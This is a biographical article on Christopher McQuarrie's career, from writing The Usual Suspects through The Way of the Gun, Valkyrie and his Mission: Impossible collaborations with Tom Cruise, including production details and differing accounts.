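# Christopher McQuarrie: From The Usual Suspects to Directing Mission: Impossible

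## Early work and the screenplay of The Usual Suspects, to 1996

Christopher McQuarrie (born 1968) is an American screenwriter, director and producer. He won an Academy Award for the screenplay of *The Usual Suspects* (1995), a crime film best known for its surprise ending. He later became Tom Cruise's main creative partner and has directed him in *Jack Reacher* (2012) and four *Mission: Impossible* films.

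### New Jersey and *Public Access*

McQuarrie grew up in New Jersey and did not go to film school. After high school he worked as an assistant at a boarding school in Perth, Australia, which fired him after nine months. He hitchhiked for three more months, then came home and took a job with a detective agency. By his own account, he carried out about six investigations in four years there and otherwise worked as a security guard.

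McQuarrie guarded a cinema for four years, apparently the same four. Rival gangs came to the films, and he stood at the back to stop fights, so he watched the audience as much as the screen. *Christopher McQuarrie reflects on the humble beginnings*, Meichelbock's report on a panel at the 2025 Austin Film Festival, gives the two lessons he drew from the job, that the audience is smarter than the filmmaker and that nobody should make films for himself. Swinson, who also interviewed him, writes that he has had an internal test audience ever since. He drew these lessons long afterwards and may have tidied them. Still, the script that made his name, *The Usual Suspects*, depends almost entirely on guessing what an audience will assume.

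McQuarrie got into the film business through the director Bryan Singer, a friend since boyhood. Singer told the Los Angeles Times, for *Director Christopher McQuarrie’s unlikely path* (2015), that they used to make World War II films in their backyards with fireworks. McQuarrie was about to enter the police academy when Singer, just out of the University of Southern California, called him. Some independent financiers had offered Singer a first feature. McQuarrie moved to Los Angeles, and within three months Singer had the money.

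The film was *Public Access* (1993), which the two wrote with Michael Feit Dougan. Singer shot it in 18 days for $250,000, according to The Next Web's *Public Access*. In the film, a well-dressed stranger named Whiley Pritcher buys time on the cable channel of a small town called Brewster and invites viewers to phone in and tell him what is wrong with the town. At the Sundance Film Festival, the main American showcase for independent films, the jury split its Grand Jury Prize between *Public Access* and Victor Nunez's *Ruby in Paradise*, as the Los Angeles Times' *Spreading the Wealth at Sundance* (1993) reported. Critics preferred the directing to the story and characters, and no distributor released the film in American cinemas. But it drew interest from independent investors and from the actor Kevin Spacey, who approached Singer at a screening and asked to be in his next film.

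### A title, a poster and a bulletin board

*The Usual Suspects* began as a title. *Spy* magazine ran a column of that name, after a line spoken by Claude Rains in *Casablanca*. Moviefone's *The Usual Suspects* (2015) credits McQuarrie with taking the title from the column, while other accounts credit Singer. When a reporter at Sundance asked about their next film, McQuarrie replied that he guessed it was about some criminals who meet in a police lineup. The planned poster also showed five men in a lineup, with the tagline "All of you can go to hell". Singer told Entertainment Weekly (2015) that the two of them might have been over-excited by *Reservoir Dogs*, Quentin Tarantino's 1992 heist film.

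McQuarrie took part of the plot of *The Usual Suspects* from one of his old scripts, about a man who murders his family and disappears. That man was based on John List, a New Jersey accountant who did the same in 1971 and lived under another name for almost two decades. In the new script, the killer became Keyser Söze, a Turkish crime lord so elusive that the police are unsure he exists. In *How we made “The Usual Suspects”*, Singer also names Yuri, a Soviet spy in the thriller *No Way Out* who may or may not be real, as a model for Söze.

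McQuarrie took the characters' names from the Los Angeles law firm where he then worked. According to Shmoop, a study-guide site, there was a real Dave Kujan, a real Fred Fenster and a lawyer called Keyser Sume. McQuarrie expected Sume to object, so he looked in his roommate's Turkish dictionary and found *söze*. He understood it to mean talking too much, and the character who turns out to be Söze is nicknamed Verbal.

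McQuarrie had written about fifty pages when he phoned Singer and suggested an ending in which the villain has taken the whole story off a bulletin board. Singer told him that this was a reason to make the film. Accounts differ on which board gave McQuarrie the idea. Cinemore places it in the detective agency, while Shmoop places it in his office and adds that it was made by a company named Quartet, of Skokie, Illinois. The office is likelier, since Verbal claims in the film to have sung in a barbershop quartet in Skokie.

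The accounts disagree more seriously about when McQuarrie knew how the story would end. At Austin in 2025 he said that he invented the ending straight after the title and the poster, then filled in whatever it needed. Around 2000 he told Konow, in *Every Studio, Major and Minor, Rejected It*, that he had no outline, followed the question from scene to scene, and wrote index cards only after thirty pages or so, because he was losing track. The Konow account fits Singer's memory of the phone call and is probably more accurate about the first draft, which took two weeks. The Austin account may well describe the rewriting, which took another five months and, by Singer's count, brought the script to nine drafts. The two men gave the script to everyone they knew and tried to answer every question that came back, however silly. They also fought over it, and Singer recalls throwing it at McQuarrie's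 head in a car.

### Fifty rejections and 35 days

Singer says more than fifty companies turned down the screenplay of The Usual Suspects, including the ones that eventually paid for the film. The story was told out of order and full of dialogue, and the film had no star. Miramax was willing to distribute it if someone else paid for it. McQuarrie, who had written the part of Verbal for Spacey, told Konow that only Spacey had understood the script. Loyalty to Spacey made the film harder to sell, because he was not yet famous and investors wanted an actor known abroad.

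McQuarrie thought it essential to cast an unfamiliar actor. He argued that experienced viewers would suspect a famous one from the first act, because stars play seemingly minor crooks only when those characters will matter later. Viewers would dismiss a man they did not recognize, and McQuarrie came to regard the casting as the film's real trick.

A European group called Trinity then promised enough money for Singer to make offers to actors. (Singer remembers a single German financier.) The money turned out not to exist, and Singer had to ask Spacey, Gabriel Byrne, Stephen Baldwin, Pete Postlethwaite and Chazz Palminteri to sign ten-day commitments that he could show to new investors. All five agreed. The production had no conference line, so for three-way calls somebody laid two telephones on a table with the receivers reversed. The power once went off because of an unpaid bill. Singer believes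 Palminteri saved the film because he was the most bankable of the cast and had only two weeks free, which forced the investors to decide. PolyGram and Spelling Films provided the financing.

Accounts differ on how much they paid. Konow gives $5.2 million, Singer $6.5 million, and reference works usually $6 million. Singer shot for 35 days in 1994, 33 of them in and around Los Angeles and two in New York. He filmed the interrogation scenes first, so Spacey had told his character's whole false story before the cast acted out the rest of it. For the lineup, McQuarrie stood off camera and fed questions to the actors, who improvised their answers and could not stop laughing. Singer had planned a serious scene but kept the laughter.

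### How the deception works

At the start of the film, Dean Keaton (Byrne), a career criminal, lies wounded on a ship in San Pedro, the harbor of Los Angeles. A man he calls "Keyser", whose face the viewer cannot see, shoots him. The police find 27 bodies and two survivors, a Hungarian gangster with severe burns and Roger "Verbal" Kint (Spacey), a small-time con man with a limp and a useless hand.

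From here Verbal is the narrator. Kujan (Palminteri), a customs agent, questions him in an office borrowed from a police sergeant, which has a crowded bulletin board on the wall. Kujan has little time before Verbal makes bail. As Verbal talks, the viewer sees what he describes: the lineup in New York, a jewel robbery, the lawyer Kobayashi who gives orders on Söze's behalf, and the attack on the ship. These flashbacks show the testimony of a witness who has every reason to lie, although film audiences are used to taking a flashback as a record of what happened. McQuarrie says that he and Singer were too ignorant of the rules to know they were breaking one, and that their line producer had to point out that the narrator was lying.

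Kujan believes Keaton is the culprit before he starts questioning Verbal. He has pursued Keaton for years, knows that Keaton has faked his death once, and suspects that he has done it again. He also thinks Verbal is a fool. So Verbal doesn't need to persuade him of a theory. He defends Keaton, gradually concedes, and lets Kujan win the argument.

Kujan learns facts from outside the room that seem to help. The ship carried no cocaine, the supposed reason for the attack. A prisoner who could identify Söze is dead, and somebody has also murdered the prisoner's lawyer, who was Keaton's girlfriend. Kujan concludes that Keaton is Söze, that the attack was a cover for killing the witness, and that Keaton staged his own death. Verbal breaks down and agrees. All these facts would fit Verbal just as well as Keaton, but Kujan does not consider him.

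Viewers have one good reason to doubt that Keaton is the villain, since they saw him speak to a "Keyser" in the opening minutes. Singer had foreseen this problem, so during the shoot he made Byrne put on a trench coat and fire a pistol down at the spot where Byrne himself had been sitting. The shot was not in the script, and Byrne could not see the point of it. When the first cut fell flat, Singer and his editor, John Ottman, searched the footage again for anything that would make Keaton look guilty. Singer told Entertainment Weekly that the audience had to see a climax with Byrne as the villain, not just hear about it in dialogue.

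Then Verbal leaves, and Kujan looks at the wall. Shmoop's *What's Up With the Ending?* lists what he finds there: the name Redfoot, which Verbal gave to a fence, the coffee beans he said he had picked in Guatemala, and the quartet in Skokie. Kujan drops his cup, and the broken china shows the maker's name, Kobayashi. Outside, Verbal's limp disappears and his hand uncurls. The burned Hungarian has been describing Söze to a sketch artist in the hospital, and the drawing, which shows Verbal's face, now comes through on the fax machine. Verbal gets into a car driven by the man the viewer knows as Kobayashi.

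In an interview for the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, McQuarrie says this works because he fooled nobody: "You fooled yourself." People watching a story try to get ahead of it, he says, and he let them go where they were already going. On this view, Kujan stands in for the viewer, since both look for the clever solution behind the obvious one and stop when they find it.

This is a persuasive account of the script, but it is a little too modest about the finished film, because Singer shows viewers Byrne with the pistol rather than leaving them to imagine it. Singer says more bluntly that the film lied to the audience. But he and McQuarrie also gave the audience fair clues in places. McQuarrie says he wrote the film for the second viewing, and whenever Kujan drinks, Spacey looks up at the bottom of the cup.

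How much of Verbal's story is true remains unsettled, and even McQuarrie and Singer, who made it up, disagree. They discovered this the night before they were due to meet the press, when McQuarrie suggested they get their stories straight. In *What actually happened in The Usual Suspects?* he calls the resulting argument the biggest of their lives. Singer holds that the sketch proves Verbal is Söze and that nearly everything else is debatable. McQuarrie has a different scenario, and told Konow that a film that answers every question is pointless.

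### Release, reviews and the Oscar

Sundance showed the film in January 1995 and Cannes in May, where Singer remembers a long standing ovation. Gramercy, the American distributor, worried that nobody could pronounce the villain's name, so it built a campaign around the name and put "Who is Keyser Söze?" on buses and billboards. The film opened in August on a handful of screens and widened slowly. Ticket sales were $23.3 million in the United States and Canada and $43.6 million elsewhere, about $67 million in total, of which the studio received only a part. The total was more than ten times the budget on most estimates, though McQuarrie complained that the film made very little at home, and Singer thought Gramercy never understood its potential.

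Most reviews of *The Usual Suspects* were good, but Roger Ebert of the *Chicago Sun-Times*, then probably the best-known critic in the country, gave it one and a half stars out of four. He found the plot confusing and unrewarding to work out: "To the degree that I do understand, I don't care." He later put the film on his list of most hated films, while admitting he was in the minority. *USA Today* found most of the mystery too easy to predict. Manohla Dargis, in a *Spin* review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, acknowledged Singer's craft but doubted whether he had anything to say.

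Ebert's objection is the hardest to answer, since a viewer who learns that most of the story may be invented can fairly ask why he should have cared about the people in it. The BFI's *In search of lost time* offers one reply, finding as much of the film's appeal in its uneasy sense of a constantly remade past as in Söze's identity. Viewers can still enjoy that after they know who Söze is, but enjoying it may not amount to caring about Keaton or Fenster.

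At the Academy Awards in March 1996, Spacey won best supporting actor and McQuarrie won best original screenplay. McQuarrie had been certain he would lose to Randall Wallace, the writer of *Braveheart*, who was sitting next to him. The script also won the British Academy's award and an Independent Spirit Award, and in 2006 the Writers Guild of America ranked it 35th among the greatest screenplays. According to Moviefone, McQuarrie and Singer were on bad terms on Oscar night after quarrels during the making of the film, but the Los Angeles Times profile dates their first break later, to *X-Men*. McQuarrie was 27 and planned to use the prize to make more films of his own, but the studios wanted him to write theirs, and he directed only one film before 2012.

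## The Way of the Gun and twelve years between films as director, 1996 to 2008

The Oscar gave McQuarrie much less power than he expected. In Voice Media Group's *Write and Wrong*, a profile from 2000, he remembers thinking right after the ceremony that he could do whatever he wanted. But he had won for writing a low-budget crime film that someone else directed, and the studios concluded that he could write more of them. He argued with executives for years, pointing to successful films that were just as demanding for audiences and reminding them that nobody had wanted to make *The Usual Suspects* either. He eventually decided that executives wanted to minimize risk and conflict, and his own projects involved a lot of both.

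He made his living largely by rewriting other writers' scripts without screen credit. One was *Lost Souls*, a supernatural thriller with Winona Ryder. In 1997 he also wrote *The Underworld*, a 90-minute television pilot for ABC, which turned it down. In it, Kevin Pollak, one of the five men in the *Usual Suspects* lineup, played a convict trying to go straight as a computer repairman.

### Alexander the Great

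McQuarrie wanted to direct an epic about Alexander the Great. According to Voice Media Group, a newcomer named Peter Buchman wrote the script, though *Variety* reported in 1998 that McQuarrie had completed it. For a while Warner Bros. looked likely to make the film, which its chief executive, Terry Semel, supported. Then McQuarrie and his producing partner, Ken Kokin, failed to agree with the studio on a lead actor, and Warner dropped the project.

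McQuarrie thought the money mattered more than the casting. The film would have cost between $80 million and $120 million, and no studio would risk that on someone who had never directed. By 2000, after directing one small film, he agreed with the studios and said that his Alexander would have been "the single most horrific directorial debut in history". He still brought up the project a dozen times in a 90-minute interview. In November 2000 he said he was starting from scratch. In October 2001 Martin Scorsese took over as director, with Leonardo DiCaprio to play Alexander, but this version fell through as well.

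### *X-Men*

In mid-1998 Singer brought McQuarrie in to rewrite the script for *X-Men*, his film of the Marvel comic. At least half a dozen writers had already worked on it for Twentieth Century Fox. McQuarrie was supposed to take three weeks, but by October he still had not delivered it. His draft, with contributions from Singer, Ed Solomon and the producer Tom DeSanto, had more jokes than the finished film. In one, Professor Xavier turns the shape-shifter Mystique into an annoying little girl.

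Fox then hired others to rewrite his script, and a producer, Lauren Shuler Donner, repeatedly told the press that it had needed drastic changes. McQuarrie demanded that the studio take his name off the film. He called it "the most miserable experience I've had working in film" and put most of the blame on one executive, whom he did not name but accused of lying. In his account, the studio would never tell him what was wrong with the script, so the rewriting never ended.

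David Hayter, Singer's former assistant, has the only screenplay credit on *X-Men*. Hayter says that 55 percent of his script reached the screen, while other people close to the production say that McQuarrie and Solomon wrote most of the film. The dispute remains unsettled, but the basic plot seems to have survived from McQuarrie's draft. McQuarrie had given up a credit on one of the year's biggest hits. *X-Men* opened in July 2000, two months before his own film, and made $296 million worldwide.

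### A crime film on his own terms

Before that, McQuarrie had offered to write and direct a film for Fox on any budget it liked, provided he had complete control. Fox refused. Over coffee, Benicio Del Toro, another actor from *The Usual Suspects*, asked him why he did not just make another crime film. McQuarrie was afraid of being known only for crime films. But Del Toro insisted, as McQuarrie recalls in Den of Geek's *Christopher McQuarrie interview*, because nobody would let McQuarrie direct any other kind.

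McQuarrie has given two reasons for making *The Way of the Gun* that do not fit together well. In *McQuarrie on McQuarrie* (2023), an episode of the podcast Scriptnotes, he describes it as a stepping stone. He would direct a little film, then a slightly bigger one, until somebody trusted him with an epic. But he told Hewitt (2019) of *Empire* magazine that he made a crime film in such a way that nobody would ever ask him for another. He was trying to insult the same studios he hoped would hire him again. He began the script with a list of everything that a cowardly executive would forbid a sympathetic leading man to do. The first ten pages were a mock trailer full of atrocities, which he cut before filming because even he found it too extreme.

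Artisan Entertainment financed the film. McQuarrie wrote one of the leads for Del Toro, and they looked for a star to play the other. Their first choice took the script enthusiastically but never called back, and Matthew McConaughey and Matt Dillon politely declined. Ryan Phillippe, then known for the teen drama *Cruel Intentions*, asked for the part and refused to give up. McQuarrie could not picture him as a killer, so he and Del Toro tossed a silver dollar to decide, and Phillippe got the part.

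### *The Way of the Gun*

Parker (Phillippe) and Longbaugh (Del Toro) are small-time criminals who use the real surnames of Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid. At a sperm donation clinic they overhear that someone is paying a surrogate mother $1 million. They kidnap her, and her doctor then tells them that the baby's intended father is Hale Chidduck, who launders money for gangsters. They take her across the Mexican border anyway and demand $15 million.

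Hardly anyone on Chidduck's side is loyal to him. One of his two bodyguards is sleeping with his wife, and the pair plan to recover the baby, kill everyone else and keep the ransom. The surrogate, Robin (Juliette Lewis), admits that the couple's embryo never took and that her doctor is the father. The doctor is Chidduck's son. Only Joe Sarno (James Caan), an aging fixer, goes about the job calmly. He offers Longbaugh $1 million to walk away, and when Longbaugh refuses, they have a cup of coffee and complain about the state of their profession.

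In the last act, one of the bodyguards forces the doctor to deliver the baby by Caesarean section in a Mexican brothel. Parker and Longbaugh shoot their way in, but when Longbaugh sees Robin, he decides that she has suffered enough. They go for the ransom, knowing that Sarno has stacked it in the courtyard as bait. Sarno cripples them both and leaves in an ambulance with Robin, the doctor, the baby and the money.

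McQuarrie made the film as unlike the crime films of the 1990s as he could. He was tired of fast talk and wanted professionals who know what is going on and feel no need to explain it. He kept the camera nearly passive, imitating films from the 1940s and 1950s. He later told Hewitt he had missed that those films could do without fancy camerawork because they had good stories.

McQuarrie's brother Doug, a former Navy SEAL, worked out realistic tactics for the action in The Way of the Gun. In the car chase, the kidnappers and bodyguards creep around each other at about five miles per hour, and the men often get out and walk. For much of the final gunfight, McQuarrie keeps the shooter and his target in the same frame so viewers know where everyone is. Tom Cruise later singled out the slow chase as proof that McQuarrie could show character through action.

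### Reviews and money

McQuarrie kept a thick binder of the reviews, which he calls funereal, and Hewitt writes that critics eviscerated the film. The scores are milder, with 46 percent of 134 reviews positive on Rotten Tomatoes and an average of 49 out of 100 on Metacritic. Roger Ebert, who had hated *The Usual Suspects*, gave this film one star more. Elvis Mitchell of the *New York Times* admired its concentration, and the Austin Chronicle review *The Way of the Gun* (2000) found its lack of remorse fitting for a story about two men who live by the gun and expect to die by it.

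Still, critics repeatedly complained that the characters were thin and the plot needlessly twisted. Ebert objected to the carloads of bagmen who turn up only to be shot at. Another reviewer thought McQuarrie had picked the wrong main character, because the story is really Sarno's. The reviewer objected that McQuarrie tells most of it through Parker and Longbaugh, whose thoughts he hides. McQuarrie has since come close to agreeing. He now sees Parker and Longbaugh as showing what happens to people who fight the system, and Sarno as showing how to survive in it.

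In *‘The Way of the Gun’*, Fuchs told McQuarrie that nearly everyone in the film treats Robin as meat, and wondered whether that was the point. McQuarrie replied that the film came out of frustration with the rules about characters. This explains why he wanted to break the rules, but not why Robin, who is pregnant, should suffer most from his breaking them. Longbaugh's change of heart, very late in the film, is the closest it comes to an answer.

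Admirers like the film for much the same reasons that others dislike it. Washington Free Beacon's *Christopher McQuarrie on Violence in Film* (2015) describes it as by turns smart, funny and brutal, and calls the label "Tarantino knockoff" unfair. Cinephilia & Beyond's *Intention Is Everything* treats it as a western in everything but its period. The violence is deliberately and unusually unpleasant, with little of the glamour that action films tend to give killing.

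The Way of the Gun opened in ninth place in September 2000, with $2.2 million in its first weekend, and made only about $6 million in the United States. Estimates of its budget range from $8.5 million to $9.5 million, and estimates of its worldwide gross from $13 million to $16 million. McQuarrie says it cost $8.5 million and complains that the press reported $21 million, which made the failure look worse. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so even on the most favorable figures Artisan would not have recovered the budget from its share, let alone the cost of advertising. Some accounts still call the film a minor success because it grossed more than it cost.

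McQuarrie invited his nastiest critic to lunch to find out what he had done wrong. The critic talked about his own failed filmmaking career, and McQuarrie came away convinced that reviews, good or bad, mean nothing. He blames himself for the failure of The Way of the Gun, not the critics or the marketing. He told Den of Geek in 2015 that he had killed the film by setting out to make one "that lectured instead of entertained", but he is proud of it.

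### Shut out

McQuarrie did not direct again until *Jack Reacher* (2012). He told the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences that the gap was entirely due to *The Way of the Gun*, which put him in "director jail". But he also blames a mistake he kept making, which was to write a screenplay and hand it in, believing that a studio would let him direct it if it was strong enough.

The second explanation is better. Studios had refused to let him direct for four years before *The Way of the Gun*, when he had an Oscar and no flops, so the film's failure cannot be the whole explanation. It gave them another reason to refuse a request they already disliked. The mistake applies to both periods, because a good script gave a studio a reason to buy it but not to hire its writer as director.

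In 2003 McQuarrie wrote a thriller called *Iron Curtain*, which he was to direct, and around the middle of the decade he wrote a script about Abraham Lincoln's assassin, John Wilkes Booth. Neither went into production, nor did his versions of *The Green Hornet* and *The Prisoner*, which he had been writing when *The Way of the Gun* came out. Hewitt reports that he could hardly get hired even as a writer, but McQuarrie remembers working as "a rewrite guy" throughout. Both may be roughly true, since he had no screenplay credit between 2000 and 2008 and the rewrites would not have appeared in his credits. At some point he considered leaving the business, according to Film Comment's *Christopher McQuarrie*.

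McQuarrie might have directed again several years sooner, though not on the scale he wanted. In 2004 he became a producer, and then co-writer, of a film about the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. In the interview *Christopher McQuarrie, the Proud Warrior of Valkyrie*, he says that the project's backers eventually asked him to direct it and that he was about to start when *Valkyrie* came along. It was a very small film, and another director made it in the end.

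### *Valkyrie*

In 2002 McQuarrie was in Berlin researching something else when a guide showed him the memorial to the German officers who tried to kill Hitler on July 20, 1944. He recalled in Westside Seattle's *At the Admiral* (2008) that the guide called it the city's only monument to any German who had served in the war. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg had carried a briefcase bomb into a conference with Hitler, and the plotters then used Operation Valkyrie, an emergency plan for the army at home, to try to seize the government. Hitler survived, and firing squads shot Stauffenberg and others that night.

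McQuarrie wrote the script with Nathan Alexander, using a timeline they built from first-hand accounts and the records of the Gestapo, which had investigated the plot thoroughly. Almost every viewer would know that Hitler survives. McQuarrie considered this the story's biggest asset, because viewers who know the ending can worry about the characters throughout. *The Usual Suspects*, by contrast, depended on hiding its ending.

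McQuarrie meant to direct *Valkyrie* himself for less than $20 million, with the German actor Thomas Kretschmann as Stauffenberg. But he realized he could raise enough money only if Singer directed, so he gave up directing it. Singer had just made three comic-book films in a row and wanted something modest, according to History News Network's *The Simple Job That Morphed Into 'Valkyrie'*. They had evidently made up after *X-Men*, since McQuarrie had taken a job rewriting *Logan's Run* for Singer in 2005.

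McQuarrie suggested taking the script to United Artists, an old studio that Cruise and his longtime producing partner, Paula Wagner, had recently taken over. They agreed to finance it in March 2007, and Cruise accepted the part of Stauffenberg. The budget of what had been a small film rose to $60 million and then, according to the studio, to $75 million, though rival studios suspected it was $90 million.

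McQuarrie planned to take a producer's credit for putting the project together and leave the actual producing to others. Then Wagner took him to lunch and said she understood that he was producing the film. As he tells it on Scriptnotes, he sensed that his answer would affect his whole career, and said, "I am now." Wagner explained that she had been on set with Cruise for 25 years but could not be there this time, and she wanted someone there every day as Cruise's man.

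McQuarrie barely knew Cruise, whom he had met that year, but he had known Singer since boyhood and could be blunt with him. So when Cruise wanted something changed, he told McQuarrie, and McQuarrie took it up with Singer. Cruise never had to push Singer and could enjoy working with him. The arrangement also meant McQuarrie heard all of Cruise's ideas about the film first. The two men got on, partly because both loved the films of Sidney Lumet, and Cruise watched McQuarrie work on the script and in the editing room. Cruise told him to think about making movies that audiences wanted to see, which *The Way of the Gun* had more or less failed to be.

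McQuarrie says he learned far more about writing and directing as a producer on *Valkyrie* than he had by writing and directing his own film. Some of this was practical, since he took on more responsibility as the shoot went on and saw how a large production spends its time and money. He also had to stop guarding the script, which he had co-written, because he was now helping another director make the film. He told the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences that a writer who directs his own screenplay tends to defend it against everyone and ends up merely "shooting the screenplay", when a director ought to challenge it. A producer can't defend it that way because he depends on the writer and the director.

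German officials objected to Cruise because he is a Scientologist, and for a time they refused to let the crew film at the Bendlerblock, the Berlin building where the plotters had died. United Artists moved the release date several times, and many journalists expected a disaster. McQuarrie feared that audiences had lost interest in deliberate, story-driven films without big special effects, and he says he would have stopped making films if they had. *Valkyrie* opened on Christmas Day 2008 to mixed reviews and made about $201 million worldwide.

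He did not direct again until *Jack Reacher*, four years later. But instead of only asking studios to make his movie, he began asking how he could help with their problems. Cruise wanted to keep working with him.

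## Working with Tom Cruise, from Ghost Protocol to Top Gun: Maverick, 2009 to 2022

After *Valkyrie*, McQuarrie and Cruise worked together on a draft of *The Tourist*, a thriller that Cruise then dropped out of. Around the same time Don Granger, an executive at United Artists who doubted the company would last, offered McQuarrie the Jack Reacher novels to adapt, a crime series about a former military policeman who drifts around America. McQuarrie told Scriptnotes that he had spent ten years asking to direct and had got nowhere, so he agreed only on the condition that the studio offer him the job of directing too, which it did.

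Cruise, who was not going to play Reacher at that point, read the script as a producer. He phoned the next day, said it was great, and told McQuarrie to get on a plane to Vancouver. Cruise was making *Mission: Impossible – Ghost Protocol* (2011) there and needed help with the story.

### Rebuilding *Ghost Protocol*

Cruise had played Ethan Hunt, an agent of the IMF, a secret American spy agency, since 1996. *Ghost Protocol* was the fourth film in the series, and its director, Brad Bird, was ten weeks into a 17-week shoot. He had filmed many of the exteriors and stunts but much less of the story. McQuarrie was supposed to stay for a week. He spent the first six days watching the footage with the editor and asking the heads of department which sets they had torn down, which were still standing and which they had yet to build. He could reshoot a scene only if its set still existed. If he dropped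 a scene whose set the crew had already started building, he had to find another use for the set.

Collider gives McQuarrie's account of his changes to the script. In the version he read, Ethan's wife, Julia, was dead from the beginning, and Brandt (Jeremy Renner), an analyst who had once been a field agent, blamed himself for the deaths of two nameless colleagues. The script kept other things secret, such as what was in a suitcase and what the villain was up to. McQuarrie told the studio to hide everything the audience knew and reveal everything it didn't.

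So Brandt's guilt became guilt about Julia, whom he believes he failed to protect. The audience first hears of her death when he tells the story, about seventy minutes in, and at the end he learns that she is alive. This joined two unrelated stories. It also removed a problem with the ending, since McQuarrie thought no victory could feel complete if Ethan's wife was still dead. Much of the change was in the dialogue, which probably made it practical so late in the shoot.

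He also had to write the scenes inside the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper that Cruise climbs in the film's best-known sequence. Bird had already shot most of the climb. In Cruise's version, reported in CinemaBlend's *I Just Found Out One Of Mission: Impossible’s Most Famous Scenes*, he tells McQuarrie that a blue light means the climbing gloves are sticking and a red light means they aren't. McQuarrie immediately replies "blue is glue, red is dead" and writes the whole scene, while Bird wonders who he is. McQuarrie remembers working through the rooms with Bird, moment by moment. He may well have come up with the line on the spot, but the rest seems more likely to have happened as he remembers it.

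The studio wanted a different ending, but it no longer fitted the story after McQuarrie's rewrite, so the studio hired another writer, Damon Lindelof, to make it fit. By then Bird had shot too much material that didn't lead to that ending. McQuarrie later told Scriptnotes that the best time to rescue a film is within four weeks of the start of shooting, before or after, when the director is frightened enough to listen, and that later on directors are afraid to change anything. He had joined *Ghost Protocol* six weeks too late by that rule, and he received no writing credit for the film.

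### *Jack Reacher* and *Edge of Tomorrow*

Cruise eventually took the part of Reacher himself. *Jack Reacher* (2012), in which Reacher investigates a sniper attack in Pittsburgh, cost $60 million, about seven times as much as *The Way of the Gun*, and made about $218 million worldwide. Film Comment called it old-fashioned in the best sense and compared its lighting and mood to those of 1940s crime films. McQuarrie bans shaking cameras and sudden zooms, which he thinks directors use to hide a lack of energy. He wants the audience to understand what is happening and where everyone is. The car chase in *Jack Reacher* has no music because he treats the changing engine noise as the score.

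McQuarrie fought the studio over how to advertise the film. He did not want to do that again, so on his next film he began by asking the marketing department what it needed. By *Fallout*, he and Cruise had a rule of giving the department one shot for the trailer every day.

Three hours after he finished *Jack Reacher*, McQuarrie was working on *Edge of Tomorrow* (2014), Doug Liman's science-fiction film about a soldier who relives the same day whenever he dies. McQuarrie shares the screenplay credit. He stayed for the reshoots, which added material to hold the complicated plot together, and learned more about budgets and schedules. During this work, Cruise suggested that he direct the next *Mission: Impossible*. McQuarrie's first instinct was to turn it down, because he had seen how hard *Ghost Protocol* was to make.

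### *Rogue Nation*: action first, reasons later

McQuarrie began *Mission: Impossible – Rogue Nation* (2015) by comparing the four earlier films to see what was missing. None had a woman who was Ethan's equal rather than a member of his team. He invented Ilsa Faust (Rebecca Ferguson), a British agent working undercover in the Syndicate, a network of rogue spies led by Solomon Lane (Sean Harris).

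Then McQuarrie and Cruise planned the film around setpieces, which are long, self-contained action sequences. They chose ones they had always wanted to do and put them in a rough order, and Drew Pearce wrote a first draft to connect them. After Pearce left for another film, McQuarrie put two of the setpieces, Ethan's dive into an underwater vault and a motorcycle chase, back to back in the middle.

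Moving the motorcycle chase gave him one enormous sequence but, as he told Film Comment, it "blew up the movie". The characters' motives had made sense in Pearce's order but no longer did. Ilsa was running away from both Ethan and Lane, and McQuarrie needed somewhere for her to go. He chose British intelligence, which had not been in the story before, and had to write a new first act to introduce it. In the finished film, Ilsa takes the data from the vault to her chief in London, who erases it and sends her back to Lane. The chief turns out to have founded the Syndicate, and the last act depends on exposing him.

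McQuarrie was still writing while he filmed. In one scene Luther, the team's hacker, looks at a screen and says he has found something. When Ving Rhames, who plays him, asked what it was, McQuarrie did not know yet, but he promised to write something that would justify however Rhames said the line. Ilsa was easier to keep track of because McQuarrie had decided that she would lie only once in the film and otherwise tell the truth in circumstances that make it sound like a lie.

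An unfinished script also gave him a great deal of control, since nobody could do much until he wrote the pages. That must have appealed to a writer who had watched other people rewrite his *X-Men* script. But the director had to tolerate working this way, and the arrangement worked best when he directed the film himself.

McQuarrie had trouble with the ending of *Rogue Nation*, and in February 2015, a few weeks before filming finished, the production stopped so he and Cruise could rework it. They had looked for a spectacular finale but settled on a foot chase through London that ends with Ethan trapping Lane in a glass cell. Test audiences complained that the film seemed to end three or four times. The studio wanted cuts, but Cruise suggested music that would make the last act feel like one sequence, and the composer, Joe Kraemer, wrote it. The film cost $150 million and made $711 million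 worldwide.

### Twenty setups and no storyboards

The underwater sequence shows that McQuarrie could plan precisely when he had to. He had ten days to shoot it. Underwater, a crew can manage at most about six setups, or positions of the camera and lights, a day. He could have planned for sixty setups but chose twenty, or two a day. He told the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences that the more angles he needed, the harder the sequence would be to shoot.

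With so few setups, each take had to be long and cover what would normally take several shots. McQuarrie showed his team a video essay about Steven Spielberg's long takes, which move between views of a scene so smoothly that few viewers notice the lack of cuts. The team then made a previsualization, a rough animated version of the sequence, timed to the frame. McQuarrie also taught the camera crew and safety divers enough about visual storytelling to understand the timing. The long takes required Cruise to hold his breath for much longer than short shots would have. Accounts of his longest breath-hold range from three minutes to just over six.

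The motorcycle chase that follows was going to last eight minutes, but McQuarrie shortened it before filming and was relieved when he saw the footage. He said in a later interview that his main lesson from *Rogue Nation* was that a film needs less than its makers expect.

McQuarrie had no storyboards for the motorcycle chase through Paris in *Mission: Impossible – Fallout* (2018). He and his crew had tried to previsualize parts of it, but the camera rigs failed and they abandoned the plans. They had 70 stunt drivers and 90 minutes on a Sunday morning to film Ethan's ride the wrong way around the Arc de Triomphe. McQuarrie says they were "flying blind". The chase is probably the best evidence of his ability to improvise, though he had not intended to improvise that much.

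### What *Fallout* changed

The first five *Mission: Impossible* films had five different directors, and fans expected a new one each time. McQuarrie was reluctant to make another because *Rogue Nation* had been difficult and because people would expect the next film to outdo it. But Cruise wanted him, and that seems to have settled it. McQuarrie became the first director to return to the series. He kept his editor, Eddie Hamilton, but changed the cinematographer and composer and dropped the structure of *Rogue Nation*.

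McQuarrie wanted a more emotional film that would finally show what Ethan was thinking. *Fallout* therefore opens inside a nightmare of Ethan's, and it brings back Julia to finish the story of their marriage. Ethan also faces his first villain who is a physical threat to him, a huge CIA agent named August Walker (Henry Cavill). McQuarrie told Cruise that he would not start with action. He put the explanations at the beginning and the first big action sequence about twenty minutes in.

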